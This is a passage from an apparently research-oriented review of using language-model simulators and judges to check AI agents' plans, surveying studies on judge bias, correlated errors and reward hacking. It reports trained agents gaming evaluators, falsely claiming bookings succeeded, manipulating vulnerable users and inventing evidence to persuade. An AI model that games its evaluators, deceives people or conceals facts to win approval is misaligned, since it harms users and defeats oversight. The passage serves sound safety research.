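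*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models rated the same action more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself.

Reviewing in a new conversation seems to have a modest practical benefit, based on *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts containing 150 errors that Song had planted. Song scored each review on how many planted errors it found and how many of its reports were correct. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the score in a new conversation. The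 planted errors most like a misjudged notice were passages that a reader could misunderstand. Reviews in a new conversation found 19% of these, and single reviews in the original conversation found 18%. The reviews in new conversations were also in English while those in the original conversation were in Korean, so context was not the only difference.

The valve example depends specifically on whether the writer's reasons make a judge more lenient. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 30% when they saw a short, plausible justification. Generic text that gave no reasons for the answer didn't have this effect, and deliberately persuasive arguments were no more effective than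 plain ones. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

Explanations also made the judges less likely to reject right answers, by about 11 points. The average judge became more lenient without becoming clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If reaction simulators behave the same way, showing them the writer's reasons would mainly harm an agent that revises until predicted approval reaches a threshold, because the agent would stop revising too soon.

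Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that the effect of showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 23% of a set of factual questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 58% of its own answers when it saw only the answers and 88% when it also saw its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer of those answers when it saw the reasoning, 19% instead of 43%, because it found mistakes in it. But when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it.

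Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge its answers immediately after writing them. It accepted 61%, compared with 62% when it judged the same answers and reasoning in a separate call. A larger Qwen model accepted 63%. Seeing the reasoning therefore mattered here, but whether the judge had written it made little difference.

The agent should give its simulated tenants only the notice and whatever the real tenants already know. There may be good reason to show the writer's reasoning to a judge of factual answers, because it can reveal mistakes, but there is less reason to show it to a reaction simulator, because the real tenants won't see it.

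### Errors that different models share

Using another model as the simulator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that writes the plan. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another set, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

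Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. On the first set of questions, sharing a company was associated with about 2 points more agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy with about 5 points more. A manager who replaces one leading company's model with another's may therefore gain less independence than expected.

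A judge model scores a writer model too highly when the two share mistakes. Suppose the writer answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge answers 80 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches the judge's own answer. If the two models gave the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15 questions, the judge credits the writer with 64 correct answers instead of 60. If they gave the same wrong answer to 12, the score rises to 67. A model that marked its own answers this way would give itself nearly full marks.

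Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't recognize a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Their third test is closer to predicting a reaction, because it had no definite answers. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This may exaggerate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because any quirk in the human ratings counts as an error for both models.

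Even so, the figure gives an idea of what a second model could miss. In the earlier example, the agent chose the best of 16 notices, with a predicted approval of 72% and an actual approval of 66%. A second simulator with errors of the same size, and a correlation of 0.65 with the first, would predict about 70%. It would reveal only 2 of the 6 points of overstatement. (A panel of several evaluators has the same difficulty if their errors overlap.)

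### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to overrate its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all eight answers. Every model favoured its own answers, even when the other judges ranked that model near the bottom. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

A model might rank its own answers highly simply because they are good, so the comparison with other judges matters. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes this point and recommends human scores as a reference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses separate "gold" judgments for the same purpose.

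Familiar wording seems to explain only part of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were about equally familiar to the judge and still found some self-preference, which was stronger when the judge recognized the text as its own. Context can also contribute. In word-association tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at the time.

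Other studies found little or no favouritism. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which has models write operational plans, no judge favoured its own model family by more than 0.03 points, less than the uncertainty in any one model's score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had a Claude model and a GPT model judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and neither was significantly more lenient towards its own family. These results don't contradict the medical study, because they measure favouritism towards a judge's model family rather than towards the judge's own answers.

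If the simulator overrates all of the agent's drafts by the same amount, the agent will still choose the same draft, but it could reject a better notice written by the manager. This self-preference can also vary between drafts. In the rubric study, it grew with length on two benchmarks, so an agent might raise its score just by making the notice longer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which an optimizer rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge rewarded. The scores rose although the new text added nothing, which the paper compares to the essay experiment. Repeated revision could pad the hot-water notice in the same way, with "we value your patience" appearing once in the first draft and four times in the fifth.

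### Agreement between a model's two roles

If the simulator confirms that a plan would work as the writer intended, the model might just be applying the same idea twice. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often this happens. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, then asked it whether its output had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the rewritten question. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

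On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models averaged 0.89 when they had to confirm that an example they had written was valid, but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test. A model can therefore reject its own work, which gives a self-review some chance of finding mistakes.

But Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' scores on a medical exam. This pattern held only between models; a single model didn't make more mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. With ten models and no experimental control, the study can't show that consistency causes mistakes. It does show that a manager shouldn't choose a simulator just because it reliably agrees with the writer.

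### Is self-simulation always worse?

Some results in favour of simulated audiences came from a model judging its own text. In Liu and colleagues' messaging study, GPT-4 wrote the messages and simulated the audiences, and its choices still beat a random pick by about 0.7 points on average. Pan and colleagues' offline judge stayed close to human raters on essays it had rewritten. College essays and everyday messages are common in training data, so a model may predict reactions to its own text well in familiar cases like these.

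A different model can also be a worse judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write programs and judge whether they worked. It accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. A model from another family, Gemma-3-12B, accepted 60% of them, while a larger Qwen model accepted 26%. All three accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, more than twice the share expected if their errors were independent.

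Zhou also used these judges for best-of-K selection, choosing from 16 programs for each problem. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, its approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the one it chose from 16. Selection raised true success only from 27% to 29%. Using the larger Qwen model as the judge reduced the gap for the chosen program to 38 points.

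The manager needs a simulator that accurately ranks the drafts this particular agent writes. Sharing weights with the writer may make the ranking less accurate, but so may having less information about tenants. In the example with 16 notices, the simulator's errors had a standard deviation of 5 points. If the manager switched to an unrelated model whose errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, predicted approval of the chosen notice would rise from 72% to 77%, while actual approval would fall from 66% to 65%.

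The same model can also judge better if it works out its own answer first. When Zhou's larger judge had to write its own program before judging, the gap for the chosen program fell from 38 points to 23. In another test, a writer trained to win a model's approval gave it wrong answers to school maths problems. The model accepted 72% of them when told to recompute each answer, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. The benefit depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. The small Qwen model became slightly worse at choosing programs when it wrote its own first, because those programs were mostly wrong.

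An agent could adapt this by asking the simulator, before showing it the notice, what tenants would want to know about a two-day outage. The simulator might list the reason for the delay, and the agent would see that the notice never mentions the valve. This wouldn't correct a false belief about email, and Zhou tested the method only on problems with a definite answer.

### Separating shared weights from shared context

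Replacing the simulator in a single system can't show whether shared weights matter, because some simulators are more lenient or easier to work with than others, whether or not they share weights with the agent. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across different simulated users.

A better experiment would have two models of similar ability, A and B, each write notices for both simulators. People who see only the finished notice would say whether they accept it, which would give the overstatement for each pairing of writer and simulator. The following numbers are invented.

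| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 10 points | 9 points |
| Writer B | 6 points | 11 points |

Sharing weights adds 3 points of overstatement, since pairs with the same model average 10.5 points and mixed pairs average 7.5. The effect appears to be only 1 point when looking at writer A alone, because simulator B's predictions are 2 points more favorable on average.

The researchers would run all four pairings twice, once with the simulator seeing the whole writing conversation and once with it seeing only the notice and the facts tenants have. The difference between the two runs would measure the effect of shared context, and comparing the 3-point figure across the runs would show whether context makes shared weights more harmful. A third run could include an unrelated conversation of the same length, in case long inputs alone make the simulator less accurate. Each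 pairing would need the same number of drafts, because searching over more drafts increases overstatement by itself.

To separate false beliefs from taste in wording, the researchers could repeat the experiment after giving the writer and the simulator accurate records of the tenants, such as how many opened the last three emails. If the effect of shared weights shrank, false beliefs would explain at least part of that effect. The researchers could then have a person rewrite each final notice in plain language without changing its content, and score it again. If the simulator's score fell but people's approval didn't, the original wording had been inflating the simulator's score.

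## What happens when agents are trained against simulated people

Besides letting an agent revise single plans, developers can train it against simulated people by running thousands of conversations and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This optimizes more strongly than revising a single plan because training combines evidence from many conversations, so the agent can learn to exploit simulator errors that are too small to matter in any one of them.

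### How training magnifies small errors

Suppose the simulated tenants overrate any notice that contains "we value your patience" by 2 points. The property manager's agent writes 16 notices about the hot water, half of them with the phrase, and their scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 7 points, as in the earlier example. The highest-scoring notice will contain the phrase about 63% of the time, up from 50% if the phrase had no effect. The agent couldn't tell from these 16 scores that the phrase helps, because the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 3.5 points. But if developers collect 16 such notices for each of 1,000 outages, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points, and the 2-point advantage is obvious. Training on those scores can then lead the agent to use the phrase in nearly every notice.

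Training experiments can therefore reveal which errors a simulator contains and which way they push an agent. They can't show how many drafts an agent would need to find the same error while writing one notice, and a search over ten or twenty drafts would often not find it. A single search can also find errors that training would miss. If the simulator overestimates how well an empty promise of compensation will work only for one building with an unusual lease, the error will hardly affect an average over 1,000 buildings.

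Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared training with search on the same budget. They built 72 simulated environments, each with rules and a way to score points under them. For 32 of these, they took real regulations, such as those on drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. One language model wrote plans to score as many points as possible, and another, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the results.

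With 60 plans per environment, training found strategies that matched 61% of the missing amendments. Best-of-N sampling found 54%, and repeated prompting with a growing list of banned strategies found 43%. Training had no such advantage in the 20 environments set in fictional worlds, where it found 52% and best-of-N sampling found 61%. What the model learned did carry over to new cases, though. After training only on the real regulations, it did over 15 points better on the invented ones than models trained on those directly. (This figure is for the best of several checkpoints, so the optimizer's curse has probably inflated it.)

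### Learning the habits of one simulator

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can adapt too closely to the simulated person it practises with. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customers' requests, while another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. The customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other, so the customer was much more predictable in the first run.

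The agent with the predictable customer improved faster and earned higher rewards. The researchers then tested both agents on a separate benchmark, τ²-bench, with two models playing the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first agent's scores stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1, its scores on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first agent.

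The benchmark tasks were new to both agents, but the decline appeared only when the simulated customer was different too. A manager who tested an agent on new outages with the same simulated tenants could miss a similar failure.

The reward in this experiment depended on whether the agent had made the right changes to a database, and the simulated customer never gave a verdict. An agent could still benefit from the customer's habits, for instance by learning phrasings that get DeepSeek-V3.2 to volunteer extra hints. Zeng and colleagues favour this explanation, but the scores also fit a simpler one, that the agent coped badly with GPT-4.1 because it had so little practice with other ways of talking. If the simulator's verdict were the reward, training would directly optimize the agent to get favourable verdicts. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes this risk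 for simulators that agree too readily, since an agent can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task.

Raising the temperature probably solves only part of the problem. It varies what the simulated customer says, so tricks that depend on exact wording become less reliable. But it is no more likely than adding simulated tenants to correct a systematic error. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so its scores can't show how either agent would do with real customers.

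### Simulators fitted to human data

An agent should have less to exploit if its simulator behaves more like real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. Some of these users were a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two other models, given the user's goal, scored each conversation, and those scores were the assistant's reward.

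The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 when the researchers paired the assistants with different simulated users. The simulator in the last row learned from a separate set of conversations, and no assistant had trained with it.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with the fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
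| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted simulator, separate data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored highest in every row, including the rows for role-playing users it had not trained with. The assistant trained with plain role-play trailed it by only 0.2 points when tested with its own training partner, but by almost 10 points when tested with the simulator in the last row. Its gain over the untrained assistant was smaller there, but still large.

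The gains from training an assistant with plain role-play disappeared when real people used it. Suh and colleagues had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. Participants chose the assistant trained with role-play over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fitted simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with role-play 57.3% of the time.

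The test with an unfamiliar simulator therefore overestimated how well the role-play assistant would do with people. One likely reason is that the same two judges scored it in training and in the test, so it may have learned what those judges score highly. The people also did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

Training against a larger fitted simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but training against a larger role-playing model did not. This agrees with earlier evidence that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at imitating people. Suh and colleagues add that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and keeping them short, or retraining the simulator alongside the assistant. A simulator fitted to tenants' reactions to ordinary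 notices could likewise become unreliable once training makes the agent's notices unusual.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage with newer models. The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with a much smaller simulator fitted to human conversations, then tested both with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with the fitted simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The researchers didn't test either agent with real people. They had also trained their simulator to be difficult, for example by changing its requirements midway or refusing to clarify them, so some of the gain may come from practice with harder users rather than more realistic ones.

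Their simulator also writes out private thoughts before it replies. In a further version, a coaching model used these thoughts and the user's replies to write notes on how the agent could have responded better, and the agent was trained with these notes as extra feedback. The average score rose to 31.1, again with improvements under all nine users. So more detailed feedback from one simulator doesn't have to make an agent overspecialize in it, which is mildly encouraging for an agent that revises its notice to meet written objections.

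### Real approval won by bad means

An agent's high scores may not hold up with other simulators or real people, but some ways of raising predicted approval work just as well on people, such as leaving the contractor's one-day offer out of the notice.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gave an early demonstration with Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now several generations old. In one setting, a simulated user asked the assistant to make a booking, such as a restaurant table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would probably have been just as pleased until they arrived at the restaurant and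 found they had no table, so a more accurate simulator of the customer's immediate reaction would have rewarded the same lie.

An agent can also learn to exploit a weakness that few users have. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, and gave the assistant notes on each user's character. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others sensible advice. A manager's agent with a file on every tenant could similarly learn which of them accept a vague excuse. Because the researchers wrote the users' gullibility into the simulation, the results don't measure how common it is among real people.

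The harm was hard to detect and to prevent. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, and sometimes better. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. In one case it suggested that a film festival's subtitles might be tiring.

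El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer, then checked some of the results with real people. Simulated customers preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time. Real people preferred them at nearly the same rate, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

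Yet the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product also rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%. Misleading pitches were too rare to explain most of the preference. But harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training. A model can therefore win over an audience without deception, but training for approval gives it no reason to avoid deceiving people.

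### Side effects of training for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was mainly the rise in that probability. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify.

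For a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the average rise in the juror's probability grew during training from 49 to 86 percentage points with the smaller prosecutor, and from 37 to 86 with the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The habit also spread to settings not used in training, where the model had to persuade someone to view a house or change their diet.

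To find out why, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 exchanges and measured which tactics were associated with higher final probabilities, after controlling for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure to change one's mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, also did well, and the reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest.

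No real jurors took part, so it is unclear which of these tactics would work on people. Invented evidence might work if a juror could not check it. But the trained prosecutors also used sentences such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might sway a model that has to report a probability but would sound odd to a juror. The prosecutors probably used some tactics that would dishonestly persuade people and others that work only on the simulator.

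### Why a more accurate simulator closes only one gap

The transfer experiments suggest that a manager could reduce the gap between predicted and actual approval by fitting the simulator to tenants' past reactions. The gap between actual and informed approval would remain.

Suppose 60% of tenants would accept a notice that mentions the one-day offer, and 90% would accept a notice that omits it. If the simulator's errors on the two notices are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the agent chooses the notice that omits the offer 86% of the time. If the simulator makes no errors, the agent chooses that notice every time. When the agent's options are all honest, a more accurate simulator is still useful for finding the one that people like best.

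To close the second gap, developers have to change what the agent gets credit for. Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable. Before training, this reduced the number of different bad tactics per case by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one, but the effect faded during training. The model sometimes identified a tactic as unacceptable in its written reasoning and used it anyway.

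Subtracting points for each bad tactic worked better. After 200 training steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer bad tactics than before training. The penalty reduced pressure more than it reduced distortions such as invented evidence. It also limited how much more persuasive the prosecutors became. For the smaller model, the juror's change of mind grew by about 27%, compared with about 75% in the earlier runs that rewarded persuasion alone, though the instructions differed slightly between the two. The best results came from adding examples of honest persuasion before training with the penalty.

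The penalty works only if the evaluator recognises the bad tactics. In this study the same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the remaining tactics, so some of the reduction could reflect tactics it failed to detect. For the hot-water notice, a penalty might deduct points for every relevant fact that was available to the agent but missing from the notice. The evaluator would then need access to the manager's correspondence with the contractor as well as the notice.

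### Can an agent predict its simulator?

One result seems to count against the idea that trained agents exploit their simulators. Liu, Mou and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had found loopholes in the rules or merely learned what Gemini 3 Flash scores highly. They collected 441 pairs of plans. In each pair, both plans responded to the same prompt, but only one had scored points. They then asked the policy, the model that writes the plans, which plan in each pair the scoring system would rate higher.

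The policy picked the successful plan 53.7% of the time. Each pair of plans appeared in both orders, and accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second. The researchers attribute most of this small advantage over chance to a preference for whichever plan the policy saw first. They take the result as evidence that the model's strategies do not simply come from the simulator's preferences.

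This makes deliberate exploitation less likely, since a model that understood the simulator's weaknesses should have picked the winner more often. But exploitation doesn't require understanding. Tian and colleagues' planner exploited a fault in its world model without any information about the fault. Training similarly makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the model can explain why it scores well. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors even became worse at recognising invented claims as they learned to invent more of them. In a separate experiment, training made that recognition nearly perfect, but the number of bad tactics hardly changed. A model's account of its own behaviour may be a poor guide to what training has taught it.

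The test also does little to separate the two explanations. The model had the rules and the scoring criteria in its prompt, and a plan that uses a real loophole should score well under them. So if the model's near-chance guesses show that it hadn't learned the simulator's quirks, they also suggest that it couldn't identify which plan used the rules better. In describing the test, Liu, Mou and colleagues also don't specify whether they questioned the model before or after training.

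The researchers have better evidence that many of the loopholes were real. On the historical regulations, 91% of the strategies found in training matched an amendment they had removed. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

People also checked how the simulator had interpreted 64 plans, and 90% of their judgements accepted its interpretation. The researchers took those plans from early, middle and late in training and did not select them for high scores. Misinterpretations could be more common among the top-scoring plans because of the optimizer's curse. The researchers could check for this by giving the highest-scoring plans to a different simulator, much as Zeng and colleagues tested their agents with GPT-4.1.

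## Checking the plan with an evaluator the search has not used

The simulator's score is a poor test of the notice an agent has chosen, because the agent chose the notice for that score. A better test is a held-out evaluator, meaning one whose verdicts the agent has not used to draft, revise or select the plan. It could be another language model, the same model under a different prompt, or a few real tenants. Any of these stops being held out once the agent uses its verdicts to change or choose the plan.

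The agent has had no chance to select for a held-out evaluator's errors, so the evaluator's score avoids the optimizer's curse. But the evaluator can still be inaccurate, and it may share some of the simulator's errors. For example, if the notice describes two days without hot water as "a brief interruption", the phrase could mislead a held-out model as easily as it misled the simulator.

### How much a second verdict adds

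In the earlier example, the simulator approves 18 of the agent's 100 drafts, 9 that the tenants would accept and 9 they would reject. Suppose the agent sends all 18 to a held-out evaluator that also approves 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. The result depends on how often the evaluator and the simulator approve the same bad drafts.

| Overlap between simulator and evaluator | Good drafts both approve | Bad drafts both approve | Share that are good |
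|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Half of the simulator's false approvals shared | 8.1 | 4.95 | 62% |
| All verdicts coincide | 9 | 9 | 50% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the evaluator removes nine-tenths of the bad drafts. In the middle row, 4.5 of the 9 bad drafts contain something that makes both models misjudge them. All of these pass, as does a tenth of the other 4.5. If the two models' verdicts always coincide, the evaluator removes no drafts.

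A check can even slightly lower the share of good drafts, to 47%, if the evaluator approves all nine bad drafts and separately makes the mistake of rejecting some good ones. Adding more evaluators doesn't help much. If every model approves the same 4.5 bad drafts, a third evaluator leaves the share at about 62%, because it rejects almost one good draft and less than half of a bad one.

### When the verdict prompts another revision

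If the held-out evaluator rejects the notice and the agent writes another for it to check, the evaluator is no longer held out, because its rejection has guided the search.

Trying again after the evaluator rejects a draft does little damage if the agent uses nothing it learned from the rejection, because the simulator and the evaluator then act as one stricter simulator. If their errors are independent, 90% of the drafts that pass both are still good. If no good draft exists, the chance of a false approval within thirty drafts is 26%, compared with 96% for the simulator alone.

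The evaluator's score becomes more biased when the agent uses it to choose a notice. In the example where the agent picks the best of 16 notices, the simulator predicts 72% approval and actual approval is 66%. An evaluator with independent errors of the same size would score that notice correctly on average, at about 66%. If the agent instead runs the whole search eight times and sends the winner that the evaluator scores highest, the evaluator's score for that notice would be about 75%, and about 70% of tenants would accept it. The tenants get a better notice, but the evaluator overstates its approval by almost as much as the simulator overstated approval of the first one.

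If the evaluator gives reasons as well as a verdict, the agent can edit the notice to satisfy them, and can find the evaluator's blind spots as it found the simulator's. To keep the final check independent, a manager therefore has to avoid telling the agent about a rejection, perhaps by finishing the notice themselves, or use a new evaluator for the next version.

### What averaging removes

Using several evaluators and averaging their scores seems like an obvious improvement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors this removes. Suppose each evaluator's error on a draft is the sum of a part c that all the evaluators share and a part u that is its own, and that all these parts are independent. For J evaluators,

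variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores around their average. Adding evaluators shrinks the individual part towards zero and leaves the shared part untouched. Disagreement depends only on the individual part. Five evaluators might therefore score a notice anywhere from 50% to 90% and have an average that is nearly right, or all score it at about 90% and all be wrong.

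No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all five evaluators share. Five scores of about 90% are equally consistent with a notice that 90% of tenants would accept and one that only 60% would accept but every evaluator overrates by about 30 points. To tell these cases apart, the manager needs information from outside the panel or a further assumption about how the evaluators err.

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much a search can exploit the average. If v is the variance of its error, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement for the best of K drafts is at most

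√(2v log K),

plus any error that is the same for every draft. With a standard deviation of 5 points and 16 drafts, the limit is 11.8 points, about twice the overstatement in the worked example. With 256 drafts it is 16.7 points. The limit grows slowly with K, and averaging lowers it for every K by reducing v.

If errors are occasionally very large, like the one on the empty promise of compensation, their distribution has too heavy a tail for v to be the ordinary variance, and the constant that replaces the variance could be much larger. The result also covers an agent that revises in response to scores, but only if the next draft's error still averages zero given everything the agent has seen. An agent that keeps using a blind spot it has found breaks this condition, because its next draft's error will probably be positive too.

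The researchers tested averaging on 120 school maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a small model that was right only 3% of the time. When they chose answers by the average score of five automatic judges, they were right on 10% of problems, about 3 points more than with a single judge. Averaging also reduced the overstatement. They tried several other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest one and giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors, but none clearly found more right answers than the plain average.

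### How many votes a panel is worth

If r is the average correlation between the evaluators' errors, and all the errors have the same variance, then J evaluators reduce the variance of the average as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent ones would. With no correlation, this effective number of votes is J. With perfect correlation it is 1. However many evaluators the manager adds, it never exceeds 1/r.

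In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. A hundred models with the same average correlation would give only about 2.5.

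The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

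Picking models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even stronger correlation among newer models. Their judges chose the better of two responses. The table gives the results on 400 pairs, with small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) for comparison.

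| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were all wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, which fits Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more mistakes. Leading models and small ones made fairly different mistakes, so the mixed panel had the highest number of effective votes. It was still less accurate than the three-model panel because the small models were often wrong. Effective votes measure how far averaging cancels errors, so a manager also has to consider how large the errors were before averaging.

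In the table of tenant verdicts, sharing half of the false approvals means an error correlation of 0.5 on bad drafts. At a correlation of 0.56, about 60% of the notices left after the second check would be good. Correlations for tenant reactions may differ from those for sentence pairs and chatbot responses, but a manager would need evidence before assuming they are much lower.

The average correlation can also hide important errors. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes were concentrated in a small group of judges, the correlation across the whole panel could fall even as its majority vote became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new cases.

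### Whether gains carry over to another judge

Researchers can test how much an optimized text's score depends on one judge's quirks by scoring the text with a different judge. Several groups have done this with prompts, which they revise much as an agent revises a notice.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, which Hu and Tang also tested, to improve the instructions of an agent that writes reports with citations (*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*). Small OpenAI models judged whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the best prompt and by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. When the researchers rescored 12 of those tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same 12.

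Much of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the topics changed, but the rest remained when a different judge scored the results. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the improvement was larger with Claude as the judge. Still, the result suggests that some of the optimizer's edits were useful, such as requiring the agent to check that a page supports the specific claim. One of the researchers also labelled 48 citations by hand and agreed with the original judge about factual support 80% of the time.

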